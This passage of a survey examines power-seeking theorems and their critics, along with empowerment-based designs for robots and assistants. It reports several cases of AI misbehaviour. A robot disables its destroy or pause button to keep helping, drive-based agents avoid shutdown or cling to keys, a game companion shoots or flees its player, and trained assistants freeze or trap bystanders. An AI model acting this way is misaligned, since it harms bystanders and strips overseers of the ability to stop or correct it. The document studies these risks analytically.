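Empowerment is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about what it will later sense. Like POWER, it is lower for a switched-off robot than for one that can choose among three rooms. Turner and colleagues nevertheless think POWER is the better measure for agents of this kind. One of their objections is that the designer has to choose a horizon for empowerment, and neither the agent's goal nor its discount factor determines which one to use.

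Empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps considered is odd or even. Suppose a robot has to move at every step, and can only go from a hub to one of four rooms or from a room back to the hub. If it starts at the hub, then after an odd number of steps it could be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number of steps it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The value keeps alternating however far ahead one looks. POWER instead counts every future step, weighted by the discount factor, and converges to a single value as the discount factor approaches 1.

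Empowerment also leaves out the states an agent passes through before the final one. Suppose a robot spends the morning in one of two rooms and the afternoon in one of two others. In one building, its morning choice fixes its afternoon room. In a second building, it can choose again at noon. Its empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether we look ahead to the morning or to the afternoon. But if each room has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best choices earn an average total of about 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole sequences of states might handle such cases.

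The two measures also value additional options differently. Going from one state to two adds 1 bit of empowerment, and so does going from 1,000 states to 2,000. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the first change adds about 0.17 to POWER and the second about 0.0005. An agent with an ordinary goal of this sort soon gains little from more options, while a drive for empowerment keeps rewarding it for doubling them. How quickly the gains shrink depends on the goal, though. An agent that wants one particular state out of a million, and doesn't yet know which, gains as much from the second thousand states as from the first.

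POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice of reward distribution. If the only possible reward is for being off, the off state has the highest POWER. The measure can also credit an agent with abilities it doesn't have. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version that counts only what the agent would achieve with policies it knows how to find. Under that version, an agent can gain power just by learning.

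### From theorems to real agents

At the end of their paper, Turner and colleagues go beyond what they have proved and conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Philosophers have objected to this step and to the broader argument behind it.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and that they'll pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems support something closer to the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein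 and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent from what it would do under rearranged rewards. In the dock example, the robot that gets 4 for being off will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would have kept it running. The theorem is informative only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of those other rewards. Thorstad compares this with a person who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of the person's values would favour one of the crimes, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one.

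Turner would answer that designers don't yet know how to give an AI decent values reliably, so we can't treat its goals as we would treat a decent person's. The disagreement is then about how training goes wrong. The count of rewards is a reasonable guide if errors scatter an AI's goals widely, but not if training usually gets close to what the designer wanted. We can't settle this from the theorems, because they don't include training. Christian Tarsney, who defends part of the case for power-seeking in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says the exact odds may not matter much, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

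#### Dreamland

In another objection, which he repeats in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad imagines that the designer replaces the robot's off state with Dreamland, a set of 100 connected dream states. The robot harmlessly counts sheep there and can never leave Dreamland. It could now settle in any of 103 states, 100 of which are dreams. If all the rewards are different, a patient robot goes to Dreamland under about 97% of the ways to assign them to states.

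If we trust this count, a designer can solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible robot would see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike, but then we are no longer relying on the number of states, and the argument that robots avoid shutdown depends on "off" being a single state among many. This dilemma is hard to escape because the number of states depends partly on how someone chose to describe the world.

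A robot with a built-in drive for empowerment, by contrast, would go to Dreamland if its sensors could tell the dreams apart. It would have log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of empowerment there and only 1.6 bits in the three rooms. It would have no reason to treat all the dreams as alike, because its reward increases with the number of states it can tell apart. Dreamland is in effect a larger version of the panel of switches that could keep such a robot in one place all day.

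#### Draining resources

An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. As Thorstad describes the theorem, the world is divided into regions, and an agent moves resources between them. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use the resources elsewhere. It will also strip a region it does care about if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose by doing so.

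Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans. He points out that the designer decides how much the agent cares about each region. If the agent cares enough about the region where people live, the same theorem implies that it will bring resources there. This is a fair reply when the designer can name what matters. It is weaker for side effects, because a vase the designer forgot about is like a region the agent doesn't care about.

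#### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are picked at random, which is the strongest assumption in favour of power-seeking. Gallow finds that rational agents would then tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires and keep more options available. These tendencies don't include seeking power in general. Thorstad reports two of Gallow's reasons for thinking that an interest in options needn't lead to disempowering people. Having fewer people to interact with closes off some options, and an agent that tends to keep options available needn't try to make them as secure as possible.

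Even the item about desires can be disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary but denies that they are empty. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for how things turn out. If a position widens that range in every direction, any agent with a goal will accept some small risk of a bad result to reach it. Under some idealised assumptions, survival usually widens the range in this way, because a destroyed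 agent can no longer affect anything, while a surviving agent could normally get the same result as its destruction by doing nothing.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose unless we know something about their goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves a chance of 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally should take the first option, which makes a good result certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

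This limit matters less when an agent has a chance at nearly unlimited power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence would be a good guide to how such agents would behave, but a much poorer one in a world like the present, where nobody can realistically hope for such power and seeking it means giving up a good deal.

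An agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, in his sense of the word. Bales similarly points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems become very powerful, showing that people lose power as a result requires a further argument.

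### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

In all of these arguments, power is a means to something else. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that power-seeking can also come directly from empowerment and curiosity, even in an agent designed only to maximise reward. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable world and plans perfectly. No real computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every plan.

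Their derivation starts with the usual way of estimating empowerment. Exact empowerment requires hindsight probabilities, meaning how likely it is that the agent took each sequence of actions, given how things turned out. These are hard to compute, so researchers replace them with a guess and improve it. The resulting estimate, called variational empowerment, is

estimate = I − D

where I is the information that the actions carry about the outcome, and D measures how far the guess is from the true hindsight probabilities. D is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed I.

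Hayashi and Takahashi then replace the true hindsight probabilities with the optimal policy, and the guess with Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions. D becomes the gap between the agent's policy and the optimal one. Earlier work showed that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, and they assume that this gap shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI learns. They treat closing the gap as equivalent to maximising the estimate, and conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment.

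The last step doesn't follow. When D reaches zero, the estimate equals I, but I may be large or small. Suppose one robot is in a hall where its actions carry 2 bits, another is in a locked cupboard where its actions carry none, and both start with a gap of 0.5 bits. As they learn, the first robot's estimate rises from 1.5 bits to 2, and the second's from −0.5 to 0. Each estimate is now as high as it can be in that robot's location, but the second robot is still in the cupboard. To seek power, the agent would have to choose its location to make I large, and nothing in the derivation requires it to do that.

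The loading dock is a counterexample. When "off" has the highest reward, the optimal policy is to switch off. A robot that learns this policy closes the gap completely and ends in a state with no empowerment.

The substitution before that step is doubtful too, because hindsight probabilities concern actions the agent has already taken, while a policy concerns actions it is about to take. Hayashi and Takahashi also use the agent's full history as the outcome, and they define that history to include its actions. Knowing the history therefore means knowing the actions for certain, so *I* measures only how varied the actions were. A robot scribbling random symbols in a notebook would score well.

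They connect this to curiosity through active inference, a theory in which agents minimise a quantity called free energy. Free energy has one term for prediction error and another that is the negative of the estimate above. But the agent minimises that second term by improving its guess, so the same problem arises. A robot could keep prediction error low by staying in the cupboard, where nothing unexpected happens.

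Hayashi and Takahashi also give an informal example in which an agent chooses between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little, and both offer the same short-term reward. They argue that an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control, because it offers more chances to discover valuable strategies later. But that is an instrumental reason, and an agent interested only in external reward would also have it if it looked far enough ahead.

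They report no experiments and describe their results as mainly conceptual. Their broader point is that an agent can seek power for reasons other than its usefulness. This is true of any agent whose designer rewards it for empowerment, but there it follows directly from the reward, without the theory of AIXI.

### What a built-in drive adds

Most objections to the theorems don't apply to a built-in drive. Thorstad can ask why an agent would have one of the many rewards that favour power and not one of the few that don't. But if the designer has written empowerment into the reward, the argument no longer depends on how many rewards favour power. Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. A built-in drive for empowerment is evidence that the agent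 likes it.

A drive can also override a task that would have led the agent to give up control. At the dock, the robot with a discount factor of 0.9 chose to switch off under the 6 arrangements that gave it 4 per step for being off. Going inside was least attractive when the hall was worth 1 and the best room 3, for a discounted average of 2.8 per step. The designer could add a reward of w for each bit of empowerment, measured one step ahead. Every room provides about 1.6 bits and being off provides none, so if w is more than about 0.76, the added reward outweighs the difference of 1.2 and the robot stays on under all 24 arrangements.

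The drive also persists after the task is done, so the robot still has a reason to keep the master key. Even a very small reward for empowerment is enough, because no task reward is left to outweigh it. The drive doesn't depend on what the task is either, so it rewards a robot for taking the key even if the robot only has to vacuum one open hall and has no use for it.

However, a drive for empowerment rewards control regardless of what the control is for. An agent that needs power for some larger purpose has to get a kind that serves that purpose, such as money or access to computers, whereas an agent with this drive is rewarded for any distinguishable options within its horizon. A panel of switches may be the easiest place to find them. The agent is therefore less likely to seek the kinds of power people worry about most, unless those also offer the most options.

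The drive's horizon determines which effects count as control, as with the key in the locked room, and the discount factor determines how far the agent will go to reach a place where it has more control. A short horizon therefore keeps the agent's interests local only if the agent also discounts future rewards heavily.

Suppose a robot would have 3 extra bits at every step from its arrival at a workshop 50 steps away, but would lose 1 bit at every step on the way. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total discounted loss is about 18 bits and the gain is less than 5, so the robot stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is about 40 bits and the gain is about 180, so the robot goes, even though its horizon hasn't changed. The agents that built staircases in the block world chose only their next action, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what a patient agent with the same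 drive would do.

Training can also turn a means into an end without anyone intending it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys give the agent a little control, so this is a simple case of a means becoming an end, which Turner's *Intrinsic power seeking* suggests could happen with power in general.

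Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make this mistake. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, and it explained why that would be a bad strategy. This shows that the model understood the game, but not that it would play accordingly. Turner had already argued that an AI may know what people want from it and still do something else. A better test would put such a model in the game with plenty of keys and see what it collects.

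## Effects on other people's and agents' control

A drive for empowerment rewards a robot for having options of its own, regardless of what happens to anyone else's options. Whether one agent reduces another's control by increasing its own depends on what they share.

Suppose a robot and a person each have a switch for the same hallway lamp, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. If the person leaves their switch alone, the robot decides whether the lamp is on, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. The person also has 1 bit, as long as they can predict what the robot will do. But if the person flips their switch at random one time in ten, the robot's empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if they flip it half the time, it falls to zero. The robot could regain its full bit by disconnecting the person's switch, which would leave the person with no control over the lamp.

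So the robot has a reason to take control only from people it can't predict. The person can also lose more control than the robot gains. When the robot takes control from the person who flips the switch one time in ten, it gains about half a bit and the person loses one bit.

### Three kinds of empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that a robot should look after a person's empowerment as well as its own. Under the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, a robot may not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Salge and Polani object that robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", which even lawyers argue about. They suggest three measures that a robot could calculate instead.

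| Measure | Whose actions | Whose senses | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot keeps itself working |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The robot protects the person and stays out of the way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays within reach and responds reliably |

The first measure alone tends to drive a robot away from people. Salge and Polani describe a real robot programmed to follow a person while keeping its own empowerment high. It stayed clear of walls and did not use a narrow passage that separated it from the person. They then simulated a similar robot that shut down automatically when it came too close to someone. Its empowerment was zero inside that distance and reduced wherever the person might soon walk. With a better model of where the person was going,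 the robot could safely stay closer on the side the person was moving away from, much as the robot in the hallway loses no empowerment when it can predict the person.

In the simulation for the second measure, a laser blocked a person's path but couldn't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood right beside the person and got in the way. The laser affected the person's empowerment only when the person was close enough to cross it within the time the robot looked ahead.

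The third measure, transfer empowerment, gives the robot a reason to stay near people. In the simulation with automatic shutdown, it was highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it but not by stepping away. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable, in this case the robot's position, is a limited resource, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none.

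Transfer empowerment can also be high at a distance. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see the person, so transfer empowerment was high along clear lines of sight. The person could learn to steer the robot with gestures. However, the measure doesn't depend on which response goes with which gesture, as long as the robot is consistent. A robot that turned left whenever someone pointed right would score just as well, even though the person would have to get used to it.

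Transfer empowerment can also be measured in the other direction, from the robot's actions to the person's senses. In a computer game, this version fixed a companion character that would not follow the player through a narrow corridor because it would have fewer options there. Salge and Polani still prefer the human-to-robot version, because the robot-to-human version gives a robot an incentive to take control away from people.

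Asimov's strict ranking doesn't carry over easily to these measures. A person's empowerment can nearly always be improved slightly, so a robot that put it first would never get to the other two. A weighted sum avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani suspect that a robot with a good enough model and a long enough horizon would need only human empowerment, because it would keep itself in working order so that it could help people.

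They present all this as simple demonstrations, not a complete ethics for robots. To calculate a person's empowerment, the robot has to recognise the person and know what they can do and sense. A robot that looks only a short way ahead might save someone from falling into a pit but would place no value on a rule that limits people's freedom today to prevent damage years later.

### The game companion

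Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton developed the companion character for a dungeon game, in which it helped a player against enemies. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge described how the companion behaved when it tried to keep both itself and the player empowered. It left the player room to move and didn't stand in doorways. It killed enemies that threatened the player, and occasionally jumped in front of a bullet. It also blocked a laser that would have harmed the player but not the companion. Its incentive to do this grew as the player approached the beam, so walking up to the laser worked like a request to cross.

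The companion didn't always put the player first. In one scene that Salge and Polani describe, enemies threatened both the companion and the player. The companion moved out of danger, then saved the player, then dealt with the enemy threatening it. The player took some damage but had health to spare, and still had a companion that could help. A strict reading of Asimov's laws would forbid this, though many players would probably have chosen it.

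In one of two other results that surprised the researchers, the companion kept to places where the player couldn't shoot it. Salge said that, in effect, it thought the player was "kind of a psychopath". The companion looked only two or three steps ahead, and its model assumed that the player would choose actions at random, including shooting the companion.

The researchers fixed this by adding a "trust assumption" that the player would never choose an action that removed all of the companion's empowerment. The companion then stopped running away. The fix changed the companion's beliefs but not its drive, so it works only while the assumption is roughly true. If a robot with the same drive learned that its owner sometimes switched it off, it would again have a reason to keep its distance or interfere with the switch.

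Salge said the companion also sometimes shot the player. If the player had ten health points, losing eight or nine didn't change what the player could do in the next few steps. Shooting therefore scored the same as not shooting, and the companion chose between them arbitrarily.

The problem went away when the researchers made lost health reduce the player's abilities, so that every wound lowered the player's empowerment. Salge said that a longer horizon could also have worked, because a companion that looked far enough ahead would account for how spare health might be useful later. The researchers also had the companion give somewhat more weight to the player's empowerment than to its own. That change couldn't have solved the problem by itself, because giving the player's empowerment more weight doesn't make a shot any worse if the shot leaves that empowerment unchanged.

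None of these calculations included pain. A robot with this drive would hurt people if the injury didn't reduce their options within its planning horizon, and Salge's fix worked because it made injuries reduce those options. For a real person, someone would have to do the same for every kind of harm, including harms that leave people fully able to act.

### When helping one person costs another

The companion had only one person to look after. Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a *bystander*, someone who shares the space with an assistant but isn't the person it is helping. They define bystander disempowerment as

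D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the bystander's total discounted empowerment over an episode, first with a reference assistant and then with the trained one. The bystander is disempowered if D is positive. They use the on-policy version of empowerment, which falls when different actions start leading to the same result, as when a person can walk left or right but meets a box either way.

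Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. Suppose the trained assistant makes η more of these trade-offs than the reference (a discounted count), each costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else it does gives back at most ε. The bystander then loses overall if

ηδ > ε

The bystander loses half a bit in each of the four extra trade-offs and gets back at most 1.5 bits, for a net loss of at least half a bit. The assistant needn't intend any harm, or even know that the bystander has goals, for this to happen.

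The theorem is mostly bookkeeping, and it can count the same loss more than once, because the loss assigned to each trade-off includes what the bystander loses at every later step. Suppose an assistant stands in a doorway permanently, which takes 1 bit from the bystander at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bystander loses 10 bits in total. But each decision to stay is also assigned a loss of 10 bits, discounted from that moment, and the discounted number of decisions is 10, so ηδ is 100. The condition could then hold even if the bystander had a net gain, unless ε also corrected for the repetition. The theorem is more useful for describing how disempowerment arises than for calculating how much there is.

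#### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues then generated 400 layouts on a grid of 25 squares, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and bystander planned routes to their goals, and whenever either reached a goal, a new one appeared. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the goal it inferred the user had. Neither assistant received a reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts in each row.

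| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same row, so the assistant's objective mattered much more than its abilities. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. Under the empowerment objective, assistants that could move any box did less damage than those that had to push and pull boxes by hand. Yang and colleagues suggest that being able to move any box gave assistants more ways to help the user and made them less likely to get in the bystander's way.

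They explain the 96% by saying that an assistant serving one inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so they think an assistant using that estimate has less reason to freeze anyone. Modelling a person as random made the game companion act as if it were afraid of the player, but here it seems to have protected the bystander.

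The researchers also examined some of the worst layouts. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and spent the rest of the episode standing on the goal. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap out of them and stood in it, though not in every training run. Another froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

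In the remaining case, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment because the reference assistant acts at random and sometimes frees the bystander. Compared with a reference assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost no control. The choice of baseline therefore determines what the agent is held responsible for, as it does with penalties for side effects.

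The percentages also depend on how Yang and colleagues built the test. Their generator started the user in a spot that boxes could close off, which gave the assistant plenty to rearrange. They estimated empowerment only from where someone could be three steps later if everyone else, including the assistant, moved at random, so the estimate would miss an assistant that reliably got in the bystander's way more than three steps later. The experiment shows that an assistant can take control from a bystander while helping someone else, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in an office.

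#### Adding the bystander to the reward

Yang and colleagues tested assistants in 110 layouts where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

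Across the 106 layouts, the user reached fewer goals than with the original assistant, while the bystander reached more. In one layout that the researchers examined in detail, both were still better off than with an assistant acting at random, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant. People may not want to buy an assistant that helps them less so that it can help strangers, even if everyone would be better off with such assistants in the building.

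A sum that weights the user and the bystander equally isn't obviously fair either. It goes up when the assistant takes 1 bit from the bystander and gives the user 2, even if that leaves the bystander with none. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them could do.

### Should an AI maximise people's power?

Jacob Cannell would go much further and make human empowerment nearly the whole goal of a very advanced AI. Cannell runs a startup and has written about AI safety and neuroscience on and off since 2010, according to *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. His *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly any long-term goal an AI might have. If that is true, power helps with people's goals too, so an AI could serve people's long-term interests by making them more powerful,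 without first learning what those interests are.

This would avoid having to model human values, which are complicated, differ between people and change over time, so a small error in an AI's model of them could grow into a large one. Cannell also thinks that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous will need models of itself and of people, and a good way of estimating power. The difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one would then be whose power it maximises, and any technical obstacle to the altruistic design would probably also hinder the selfish one.

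Cannell accepts that an AI that wants to empower people will usually start by empowering itself, because it can do more for them once it has knowledge and resources. An altruistic AI and a selfish one would therefore behave alike at first, so people couldn't tell from an AI's words or actions which kind they had built. He calls this "probably bad news for alignment" and suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds where the difference would show up sooner.

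#### Wanting more than options

Power is useful for most goals because people can give it up in exchange for other things they want. A commenter on Cannell's post objected that an AI trying to empower someone would want them to collect resources and never use them. For example, spending $100 on a good dinner leaves a person with fewer options than keeping the money. The commenter added that people want fun and the avoidance of suffering as ends in themselves, even if those desires evolved because they led to power. An AI that maximised people's empowerment would therefore pursue a goal that those people don't have.

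People also give up options on purpose. Another commenter mentioned tourists who go deep underwater in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The commenter also cited an experiment by Yuqing Du and colleagues, in which an assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. With too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can go more places than one on the ground. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test, because in a longer one with limited fuel, the pilot would have to land to keep any options.

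Cannell's general answer is that empowerment should cover the long term, and that the AI can learn what people enjoy in the short term, which he thinks is much easier. This answers the dinner example, but some exceptions are long-term. Many people want a child, even though having one closes off options for decades. Cannell recognises reproduction as the main human drive that departs from empowerment, but he expects it to matter less once people have uploaded their minds to computers. Readers who don't share that expectation have less reason to accept his argument.

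The first commenter also asked about an AI that spends Monday brainwashing someone into being hungrier for power. From Tuesday on, the person is better at getting resources, so their empowerment goes up. An AI that spends Monday earning money and gives it to the person on Tuesday also increases their empowerment, and the commenter couldn't see how the two cases would differ under the formula. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would find it more effective to earn the money itself. That makes brainwashing inefficient, but the AI would still have no objection to it. Elsewhere in the post, he expects the AI would eventually want to change parts of people's minds if those parts became the limit on people's power, and that such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest.

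Someone else raised a more technical objection about what empowerment measures. They imagined a person in front of a box that encrypts the person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous empowerment because every action leads to a different future. But they can't tell which action leads to which future, so they can't use it to get anything they want.

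### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that handles the encrypting box better. They consider a wide range of goals a person might have, and estimate for each one the chance C that the person would reach it if they wanted to. The estimate takes account of the person's habits, mistakes and expectations about other people. The person's power, in bits, is

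power = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Squaring C favours reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has none.

Suppose the box has 1,024 keys, each leading to a different future, and the person doesn't know which key leads where. Their empowerment is 10 bits. But whatever future they want, their chance of getting it is 1 in 1,024, so their score on Heitzig and Potham's measure is −10 bits. The robot could raise that score to 10 bits by labelling the keys.

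The measure also gives a robot some reason to let people use their power, because a robot that never carried out irreversible orders would leave people unable to reach goals that require them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) calculates how often a robot should ask for confirmation before obeying such an order. If the person is patient and makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot should ask once and then obey. The paper's robot would also avoid offering very long lists of options, because people choose less well from them, whereas a robot maximising empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

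Neither paper requires the robot to know people's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham see this as a strength, since those goals change and are hard to infer. But as a result, the measure doesn't directly count a change in someone's goals as a loss, so it doesn't fully address the worry about brainwashing.

#### Protecting someone's last choice

Heitzig and Potham don't simply add up everyone's power, because a robot could then give a great deal to a few people at the expense of the rest. Their total is

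total = −log₂ ( 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the individual people's power, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours those with little. In the 2025 paper they use a ξ of 1. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person's term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however powerful the other person becomes. No gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

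This protection fails with a third person. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If one of them loses their only choice and the other two go from two options to five, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which raises the total. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who started with 1 bit. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except those with the least power.

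#### A key for someone else

In the 2025 paper's one experiment, a simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but couldn't open it. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. A robot with a drive for its own empowerment would also have had a reason to pick up the key, but not to step aside.

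The test used one person, one robot and a tiny grid, so it couldn't reveal conflicts between people. Based on their analysis, Heitzig and Potham expect several. A robot doing research might share all its findings and still gain more power than anyone else, because only the robot could understand some of what it found. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped them cooperate and so reach more of their goals.

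Another example in the paper is a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The person has more power if they can use the buttons, but they also rely on the robot's help with other goals. Pausing the robot interrupts that help, and destroying it ends the help. For most settings of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. If it considers its help valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too.

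This robot gets no reward for its own power or survival, yet it protects itself because, as Salge and Polani argued, a broken robot can't help anyone. According to the 2025 paper, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it thought the person was very unlikely to press it.

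## Whether training and design choices can contain the drives

The fifth premise of the argument in the first section was that ordinary design choices don't remove the problem. Besides penalizing side effects, designers can make the bonus small, switch it off after training, let it fade, forbid steps the agent can't undo, or have someone else do the exploring. Most of these remedies help with only some drives. Researchers have mainly tested them for their effect on task performance, so the evidence about side effects and power is mostly indirect.

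### Making the bonus small

The usual way to combine the two kinds of reward is a weighted sum, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

r = λ × (intrinsic reward) + (1 − λ) × (task reward)

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. A small λ can keep the robot from making a detour to the vase on the side table, but not from picking up a master key that lies on its route.

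Small bonuses can also add up. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing its job, which ends the episode, and an intrinsic reward of 1, weighted by λ, at every step until then. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth 100λ, so the robot never finishes if λ is above about 0.01. Rewards for empowerment and prediction error can both recur like this. A small weight is better at containing a bonus that comes only once, such as one for breaking a vase.

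One way to stop a bonus from taking over is to cap it. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a language model on maths problems with a bonus B for answers that the model itself found improbable. They added to the task reward r at most

ω × min( |r|/κ, αB )

α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is the overall weight. If κ is 4, ω is 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, the bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a wrong answer scores below zero however unusual it is. With a similar cap, a robot would get no bonus for keeping a key after its work was done, because the bonus is zero whenever the task reward is zero. But it would also get no bonus before its first success, when a bonus would help most.

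A designer can also replace the bonus with a penalty. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* subtracts a fortieth of the success reward whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same episode. An agent can't gain reward from this penalty by prolonging an episode, so it has a reason to finish. Still, forty repetitions would cancel the reward for one success, before discounting. The agent could also avoid a penalty by breaking a vase if its other actions would only repeat earlier observations.

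All these numbers need tuning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that most methods for language models use fixed settings, which may not suit other tasks or later stages of training.

### Removing the bonus after training

Dai and colleagues also tried shrinking the weight ω during training. The table gives each model's average percentage score on four sets of maths problems.

| Bonus during training | Average score |
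|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Shrinking in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Shrinking along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The constant bonus produced no gain on average, so designers have a reason to remove such a bonus even if they don't consider side effects.

However, removing a reward doesn't undo what training with it did to the agent's policy. The last row of the table suggests this, because the model still did better after its bonus was removed. But Dai and colleagues measured accuracy, so what lasted may have been better reasoning rather than a tendency to give unusual answers.

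The penalty for repeated observations provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained two agents from the same small language model for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. Without further training, they tested both in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where an agent has to find and move objects. The test included 128 episodes in rooms that were new to both agents.

| Behaviour in the test | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
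|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
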